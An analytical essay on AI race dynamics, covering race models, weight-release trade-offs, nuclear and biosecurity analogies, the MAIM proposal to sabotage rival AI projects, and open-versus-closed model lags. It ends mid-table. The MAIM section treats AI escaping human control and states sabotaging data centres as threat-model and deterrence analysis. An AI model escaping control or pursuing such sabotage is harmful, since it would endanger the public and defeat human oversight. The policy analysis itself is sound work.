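Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race of many rounds in which developers imitate whoever is doing well. Unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones but have a probability p of losing everything they have gained. If a large prize is near, developers as a group do better when all of them are unsafe as long as (1 − p)v is above 1, or equivalently

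p < 1 − 1/v.

Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only at a much higher risk, because an unsafe developer that avoids a setback beats a safe one to the whole prize. The condition for it to spread is

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, all developers would do better if everyone acted safely, but imitation leads them to act unsafely, so regulation can help. Above 78%, developers act safely anyway. Below 33%, making them act safely would only reduce their gains. Adding more developers widens the range in which regulation helps. When the prize is far off, developers can be too cautious, and Han and colleagues find conditions in which encouraging risk-taking would improve the result.

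These conclusions don't account for harm to people outside the race. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the racers share the damage. The thresholds for a near prize stayed the same, but this version still excluded the public's losses. Under the model, regulation would be inadvisable at a 30% chance of a disaster that killed bystanders. The model is therefore better suited to commercial failures that mainly hurt the companies involved than to catastrophes.

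### Races in which developers can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can react to a rival that cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and a disaster can happen only when the most advanced AI is ahead of that knowledge. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

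The outcome depends on the overall hazard of racing.

| Hazard of racing | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms can't sustain a safe pace |
| Between the two limits | Both racing and a safe pace are possible equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | A safe pace is an equilibrium, but constant racing is not |

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with safety knowledge would both prefer the safe pace, but neither can secure it alone. A firm does better by racing if it expects its rival to race whatever happens.

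In the middle range, the result can depend on what the firms know about each other. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer the delay before deployment, the further a firm can get by cheating before its rival responds, so a long enough delay can make the safe pace impossible to sustain. This supports openness about internal progress and contradicts the finding that ignorance is safest. The results differ because teams that make only one decision use information mainly to judge when to cut corners, while teams in a long race can also use it to make their restraint depend on a rival's.

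Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and would all suffer from a catastrophe. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to grow. A laboratory accepts another month's delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least

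Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future gains, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is how much arriving early improves the chance of winning the prize. If a rule bound every laboratory to the same pace, the delay would be justified whenever it reduced the hazard by r, because no laboratory would fall behind the others.

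In Gan's main example, with three laboratories, a racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. Racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The chance of catastrophe from racing is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four. If only one of the three adopted the slower pace, it would achieve only 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk.

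Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The benefit of delay also depends on progress in safety research. Without that progress, slower development would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow the laboratories down.

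### Complete openness and partial openness

Gan also shows that complete openness could slow the race as much as the common rule would. If every laboratory immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help to win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others equally, so the laboratory would have to weigh all the danger it added.

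This result's apparent conflict with the formula d/e, in which safety falls to zero as the lead disappears, comes from a difference between the models. Armstrong and colleagues' equally capable teams can still beat one another by cutting safety, whereas Gan's laboratories immediately share anything they gain. Partial openness might therefore be worse than either full openness or full secrecy, because it brings rivals closer in capability while still giving them something to win.

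In practice, developers share only part of their work. Gan points out that they may publish late, which gives them a head start, or keep some research private. Their publications also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Releasing weights alone discloses far less than publishing every finding, so Gan's result has little bearing on today's open-weight developers. The result also depends on all the laboratories caring equally about the danger. A laboratory that thought the risk was small could push the shared research forward for everyone, much like Alexander's Dr. Amoral.

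### Releasing a finished model

Models of races cover little of what happens once a developer has trained a model and must decide whether to release its weights. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starts from the fact that some people can get a similar model elsewhere. Skilled attackers might steal one, distil one or use a foreign release. If they find substitutes sooner than defenders do, withholding a model can delay the defenders more than the attackers.

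With Commey's illustrative numbers, a skilled attacker waits 1.05 years on average for a substitute and a defender waits 1.43 years. Without an open release, the attacker has a 61% chance of having one after a year, compared with 50% for the defender. A release would raise both to 100%, so the defender's access would increase more. But amateur attackers might have almost no other way to get such a model, in which case they would gain the most. A release could therefore help defenders more than skilled attackers and still do more harm than good.

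One compromise is to give selected defenders the model first. This works only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it forever would barely help. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) studies a similar game, in which early access leaves the attacker one generation of models behind. In that game, the effect on welfare depends on how much better the new model is than the last, not on how capable it is overall.

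Companies may also choose a different level of openness than someone weighing everyone's interests would. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), openness encourages customers to use a developer's model but makes it easier for them to switch to a newcomer later. Commey adds that a company that relies on subscriptions may withhold too much, while one that wants its model to become a standard may release too much, since the harm from misuse falls on others. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a spectrum along which developers adjust their releases in response to legal definitions of "open".

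Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then public release | 31.3% |
| Access controlled by the developer | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey allowed the assumptions to vary only a little, and in 32.3% when they could vary widely. The percentages therefore depend on how much the assumptions may vary, and are not probabilities that a policy is right. To choose between the policies, a developer would need to know how soon attackers could find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many people could do harm only with a public release, all of which Commey lists as unmeasured.

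## Comparisons with nuclear weapons, biology and software

Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most in a race to advanced AI, so people on all sides of the debate also argue from history. Physicists had to decide whether to publish findings that might lead to a bomb, and governments then had to decide what to do about a nuclear monopoly. Virologists and programmers still argue over when to publish dangers they discover. Because people can easily pick whichever case suits their conclusion, the differences from AI matter as much as the similarities.

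### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to think about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic, partly because they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work.

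Szilard tried again in early 1939, after the discovery of fission. A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Only two groups were doing the experiments that could settle this, one at Columbia University with Szilard and Enrico Fermi, and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. Szilard and his friends persuaded a laboratory in Washington, the editor of the main American physics journal and two prominent British physicists to support a plan in which authors would still submit their papers, to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them.

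Joliot refused to join Szilard's pact to keep fission research secret. Szilard had written to him in February, promising a cable if secrecy became necessary, but weeks passed without one, and the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. When the cable came, the team doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, which only two refugees seemed to be promoting. Fermi had also written to Joliot, without mentioning secrecy. The French feared losing credit and funding to anyone who did publish, and an inaccurate news report had given them the impression that Americans already had. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. According to Weart, that paper set off official nuclear research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

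Secrecy worked better a year later. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner hadn't realised that it did. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged, without government involvement, for American journals to send papers on fission to his committee, which withheld the sensitive ones.

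The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, concluded in *New report* (2015) that Szilard's efforts to hold back papers were more successful than his patent, which neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. For AI developers, the events of 1940 are the most encouraging part of the story, because they suggest that secrecy can be useful even after the basic idea is public, and that a capable rival won't necessarily discover everything independently. But the carbon secret mattered only because the Germans made a mistake, which nobody could have counted on.

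Breit also had advantages that AI researchers lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, nearly every important American paper passed through one editor's office, and because of the war, almost everyone accepted the danger. AI researchers can post their papers online without asking an editor. A company today, however, can keep its methods secret without a pact, because it has commercial reasons for secrecy and can bind its staff by contract.

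### The Baruch Plan

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised that the American and British nuclear lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 developed this into a plan for an international authority that would strictly control the raw materials for bombs. The authority would also work at the forefront of nuclear research, because a body that only enforced rules might not recognise a new threat, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains.

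The report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, insisted on adding it. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, records that he wanted violations to bring "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union found this unacceptable. According to a history from the American weapons plant Y-12, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed a ban on possessing, producing or using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

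The United States, the leader in nuclear weapons, made the offer and the Soviet Union turned it down, though one might expect the leader to be the reluctant party in such talks. Enforcement without a veto would have brought the authority close to the kind of singleton that Bostrom thought states could create by treaty, at least in nuclear matters. A state with few allies in the Security Council also had more reason to fear this term than any other part of the plan. But softer terms might not have saved the plan. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

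Supporters of an international AI project can compare advanced chips to uranium because only a few factories make them. Weights and algorithms are much harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them. Nuclear weapons also couldn't help design better ones, but AI systems might, so a lead in AI might widen by itself. This is one reason why it is only mildly reassuring that the United States held a nuclear monopoly for four years without taking over the world. Another is that it had few bombs at first and needed aircraft to deliver them.

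### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Once both superpowers had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, neither could strike the other without suffering terrible retaliation. People call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses it as a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

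where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attack. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success pays when victory is worth more than about 12. With a 10% chance, victory would have to be worth more than 910.

The paper argues that nothing similar restrains a race to AGI. A state that lost the race could not retaliate against a winner that dominated it in every field. If the winner lost control of its AI, the loser would also suffer the catastrophe, so holding back would not protect it.

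In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a substitute called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. States would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed likely to give a rival a decisive strategic advantage or to escape human control. They could begin by secretly tampering with training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. If every government expected this response, none would bid for dominance. The proposal also calls for inspections, agreed steps of escalation and data centres built far from cities. If the proposal worked, the threat of force would keep the world multipolar.

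Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on preventive attack, whereas mutual assured destruction (MAD) relied on retaliation. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and hope it would allow some years to set up a more stable arrangement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss MAIM as an alternative to racing, since mutual sabotage slows both sides down.

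A state can stop a project in time only if it recognises the danger early enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would concentrate on chips and data centres, although a new algorithm might matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials. A government could miss a breakthrough, or mistake a rival's national cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance. If it reviewed the evidence every month, with a 2% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 70% chance of at least one within five years.

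Foreign governments can learn a little about a rival's progress by examining its open-weight models, but they learn nothing from these about systems that companies keep private. Spies could find out more, but a spy who can see a rival's progress can often steal its work too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the second point circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure them.

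Critics also doubt that anyone could say what would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, calls this a "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, which they expect to take months or years to produce superintelligence. That line could be blurred in practice, since the share of Anthropic's research that AI did with little supervision rose sharply during 2026, and a rival would struggle to say which percentage justified a cyberattack.

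Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. But officials would know if the grid went down, whereas under MAIM they would have to act on a forecast of harm.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined state. MIRI points out that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises where players acted as the American and Chinese governments, each side commonly sabotaged the other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. A government that expected to dominate the world, or feared that its rival would, might accept such a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja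 think the threat of sabotage would still be useful, since a rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by continuing.

If milder sabotage failed, the next steps could lead to war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that the race itself creates these dangers, and that warnings and agreed steps are safer than improvised attacks. Their argument is persuasive if states would attack anyway, but less so if the doctrine makes them readier to attack. Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first,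 whereas MAIM requires both to stay ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja consider comparisons with MAD unhelpful, but rejecting the comparison doesn't remove the fear that states would attack too readily.

MAIM works only while data centres remain vulnerable, whereas Mazarr would disperse and protect them and have both countries promise not to attack them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if protection made cyberattacks and covert sabotage ineffective, rivals could threaten data centres only with missiles.

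Much of this disagreement is about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no one could gain total control at any single moment. If an intelligence explosion compressed those steps into a few months, a promise not to attack would do little to reassure a frightened government. MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in large data centres. These activities are easier to detect and stop, but stopping them would delay some of AI's benefits.

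### Which discoveries help defenders

Biologists faced a dispute in 2011 over whether to publish the full details of experiments on H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a rough guide to flu in humans. H5N1 rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In December an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Supporters of full publication said that health officials needed those details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents feared that someone using the details would start a pandemic, deliberately or by accident.

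Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012. Sharing the details only with people who needed them proved impractical, because no system for doing so existed. In March the board considered revised papers and approved both, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both were in print by June. No known pandemic followed, but that is weak evidence that publication was safe, since few people had the skill and equipment to repeat the work. The review also came late, after the experiments were over and the papers written. The case is a better comparison for publishing AI methods than for releasing model weights, which anyone with suitable computers can run straight away.

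Programmers have settled on more openness. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker privately and publishes the flaw later. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* why this often helps defenders. The maker can usually write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own.

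Flaws in locks are harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system by hand. Nuclear engineering differs even more from software, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

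Shevlane and Dafoe turn these contrasts into a general test. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it, if it prompts people to look for a remedy, and if a good remedy exists that can reach everyone at a reasonable cost. Researchers often excuse publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest they ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This avoids the weakness of judging marginal risk one release at a time.

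OpenAI borrowed the language of software security when it called the staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and so did critics who wanted the full model at once. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison misleading because AI often exploits social habits, which can't be patched like software. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, for example, and people can't easily stop trusting voices they know.

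Detection offers only limited protection against misuse. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help others detect such text. But when they first filtered its output through a detector, the articles that passed were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, more often than in computer security. They considered only the effects on security, so the other benefits of publication could still outweigh the harm.

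Applied to open-weight models, the test gives different answers depending on what an attacker exploits.

| Weakness | Can anyone fix it? | How fast? | Who has to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in widely used software | Usually | Often weeks, but longer on neglected machines | The software's maker, then its users |
| Trust in a familiar voice | Partly | Slowly, as habits change | Banks, employers and the public |
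| Lack of immunity to a new virus | Sometimes | Months to years, if a vaccine is possible | Drug makers, health agencies and the public |
| Safeguards that users can remove from a model | Not in copies people already have | Only in later releases | The developer |

The case for releasing weights is strongest for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair their own flaws. Programmers often tell a software maker about a flaw before publishing it, and a developer could similarly give software makers access to a model before everyone else. But releasing a capable model gives everyone a tool for finding many flaws rather than revealing just one, so defenders would have to keep finding and repairing them for as long as people used the model.

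Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that different parts of a publication are most useful to actors at different levels of capability. A new scientific insight most helps highly capable groups that had not quite reached it themselves, while weights most help people who can't afford to train a model. A developer therefore has most reason to guard its methods if it mainly fears a close race, and its weights if it mainly fears misuse.

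## Measurements of the gap between leading and open models

Test scores show roughly how long it takes for a model that anyone can download to match a leading developer's best. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and seven months. They differ because researchers test different skills and measure the delay in different ways. None of the estimates include models that companies have not released.

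### Counting the days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long several major open-weight releases lagged behind closed models. He counted the time from the day the public could first use a closed model with at least the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale, because the firm changes the tests in its main index from version to version.

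Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index. Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Anthropic had meanwhile raised the closed record to 368 with Claude Fable 5.2.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Lag at release |
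|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

These figures show no steady trend. Ergo was the best American open-weight model when it came out, but it scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone who can't or won't use Chinese models therefore had to wait about six months, rather than two or three, for an open model as good as a closed one.

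The best open model's lag behind the leading models is shortest on the day it is released, and it grows until a better open model comes out. If a new best open model appeared every 90 days, each 60 days behind on release, the lag would grow from 60 to 150 days between releases and average 105. Open weights can also lag further behind than their developer does. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but didn't release its weights until November, so the public was further behind Anthropic than Moonshot was.

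### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one general index and has a separate index for cyber skills. Barry used the cyber index to compare open and closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes hacking exercises that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to several models. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

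| Source | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Long tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI measured a different gap for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on each of two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI also built simulated computer networks for models to attack from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A long attack requires both knowledge of hacking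 and the ability to keep to a plan, and AISI couldn't tell which had limited GLM-5.2. It gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

Both figures were shorter than the lag of six to ten months that AISI had measured through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has since broadly held. On three new networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that Anthropic had released about five months before Kimi's weights.

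A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". This is consistent with AISI's figure of a four-month lag, because in April 2026, between the releases of Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen.

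Mozilla's figures show how to convert a lag into a difference in ability. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. If the time horizon of closed models doubles every T months and open models are L months behind, the closed models' horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L/T).

Mozilla estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of tasks models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. Together, these estimates imply that the best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one could. When the best closed model could handle tasks of about 12 hours, the best open one could therefore handle tasks of about seven hours.

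The gap varies with the test, even among everyday uses. Mozilla found that Kimi K3 led all models at building web pages and came within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal. But it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points at professional office work, which means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Closed models also kept a large advantage at finding facts scattered through very long documents, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%. Many of these scores come from the models' developers, who have reason to publish flattering results.

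None of the estimates can account for models that companies use internally. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had been using a model as good as Fable 5.1 for two months before releasing one, the real lag behind Anthropic in November would have been about four months instead of two. Followers have unreleased models too, but that matters less to people waiting for weights they can download.

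### How followers catch up

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. A leading company finds a better way to train models and jumps ahead, then its rivals work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. The analysis divides the history of language models into three eras: early growth in size, models that reason before they answer, and agents that carry out long tasks. With each new era, the time open models took to match the first closed model halved.

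That trend is less impressive than it sounds, because three eras give only two comparisons and someone else might date the eras differently. It also measures something different from Raschka's lag. The leader keeps improving after its first model of an era, so an open model could match that first model very quickly and still be months behind the newest one.

Published research is the most obvious way for followers to learn from leaders, but leaders withhold much of what would help followers most. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

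Leaders usually keep their best weights closed, so followers mostly learn from one another's open models. This keeps the followers close together, but it can't by itself let them catch up with a leader whose weights are closed.

In distillation, a follower trains its model on a leading model's answers. For example, the follower can ask the leading model to solve programming problems, run the answers, and keep only those that work. This can give it thousands of worked solutions to train on without paying experts to write them. The follower's model learns to imitate what the answers show, which may include how to break a problem into steps and when to check a result.

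Distillation works better with open weights. Through a service, the follower may see only the words that the model chose. With the weights, it can also see the probability the model gave every alternative at each step, so it gets far more information from each answer. A closed developer can hide its model's reasoning, limit how many questions each customer asks, and close accounts that seem to be copying, but it can't stop distillation completely while it sells useful answers to the public. Distillation also keeps the follower behind the leader, because the follower can't copy a new model until the leader releases it.

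An engineer who leaves a company for a rival may not take its code, but will remember which ideas worked and which wasted months. Knowing that an approach failed can be as valuable to the rival as knowing about a published success.

Followers also need chips, though apparently far fewer than leaders to reach the same score. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, released five months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI calls its computing estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but even with a large error, Kimi K2.5 would have taken much less computing power to train. Better algorithms and learning from the leader could both explain the difference.

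| Route | Does the leader have to be open? | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Yes | Publishing late or leaving out details |
| Open weights | No, because other followers release theirs | Fewer open releases |
| Distillation through a service | No, the follower needs only an account | Account checks and hidden reasoning |
| Staff movement | No | Contracts and better pay |
| Chips | No | Export controls and shortages |

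If a leading developer published nothing, its rivals might fall further behind, but they could still learn from it by hiring its staff and querying its models. Measurements of the lag don't separate the effects of publication, hiring and model access, so they don't show how much longer the lag would be if everyone stopped sharing.

### Prices, customers and free weights

DeepSeek's R1 made open weights a commercial threat because, by Epoch AI's figures, it cost about a thirtieth as much as OpenAI's comparable o1. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think that changed in mid-2026 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and other tasks that Anthropic built its business on.

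AISI's price comparison is cleaner than most because it matches models by ability. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 a task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. In August, DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. Even if the full cost of using V4-Pro rose 4.6-fold, a task would cost about $1.30.

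Prices have fallen across the market. According to Mozilla, the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about one-sixtieth as much in 2026 as its equivalent did 45 months earlier. Open models probably contributed by giving customers an alternative, but better chips and more efficient software also made AI cheaper to run, and Mozilla's figure doesn't separate these causes.

In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, so half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to move from testing to a finished product. When asked what made open models difficult, 27% named the cost of computing and 23% the work of installing and running them, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Developers of closed models handle most of this for paying customers, and companies such as Fireworks now do the same for open models. Cloutier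 and colleagues report that in August Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, twice as many as OpenAI's API had at the end of March.

Kimi K3 shows why a developer behind the leaders might give its model's weights away. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced the model on 17 July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. It still planned to release the weights by 27 July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that this would let Moonshot draw on chips that other companies had already bought. Those companies could serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away, and the model would gain more influence than Moonshot could have achieved with its own chips.

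Moonshot could also keep selling subscriptions and API access after others began hosting the model. It lost some sales to those hosts, but it could not have served all of those customers itself. Chan says American export controls, which restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, make releasing open weights more attractive but do not fully explain the practice. A leading company with enough chips to serve its own customers has less to gain from releasing weights, because each sale by another host may replace one of its own.

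Revenue figures so far give little support to some investors' fear that cheap, nearly equal models will destroy the leaders' profits. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. Many customers evidently pay extra for the newest model or an easier-to-use service. The leaders can spend that money on chips, so competition from free models has not yet slowed the race as some economic models suggest it could.

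### Whether the leaders are escaping

A stable lag would be less reassuring if the leaders had recently sped up and the followers had yet to respond. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which is the best evidence that one leader has sped up. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it.

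Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's scores on that version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Outsiders can't check the result because of redactions. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

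Faster progress by a leader widens the lag only if followers fail to keep up. Suppose a leader has been gaining one point a month, a follower is four months, or four points, behind, and the leader then doubles its pace for a year. If the follower gains one point a month, it ends the year 16 points and eight months behind. If it also gains two points a month, it stays four points behind, and the lag shrinks to two months.

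| Follower's response | Lag after a year | Gap in points after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at its old pace | 8 months | 16 |
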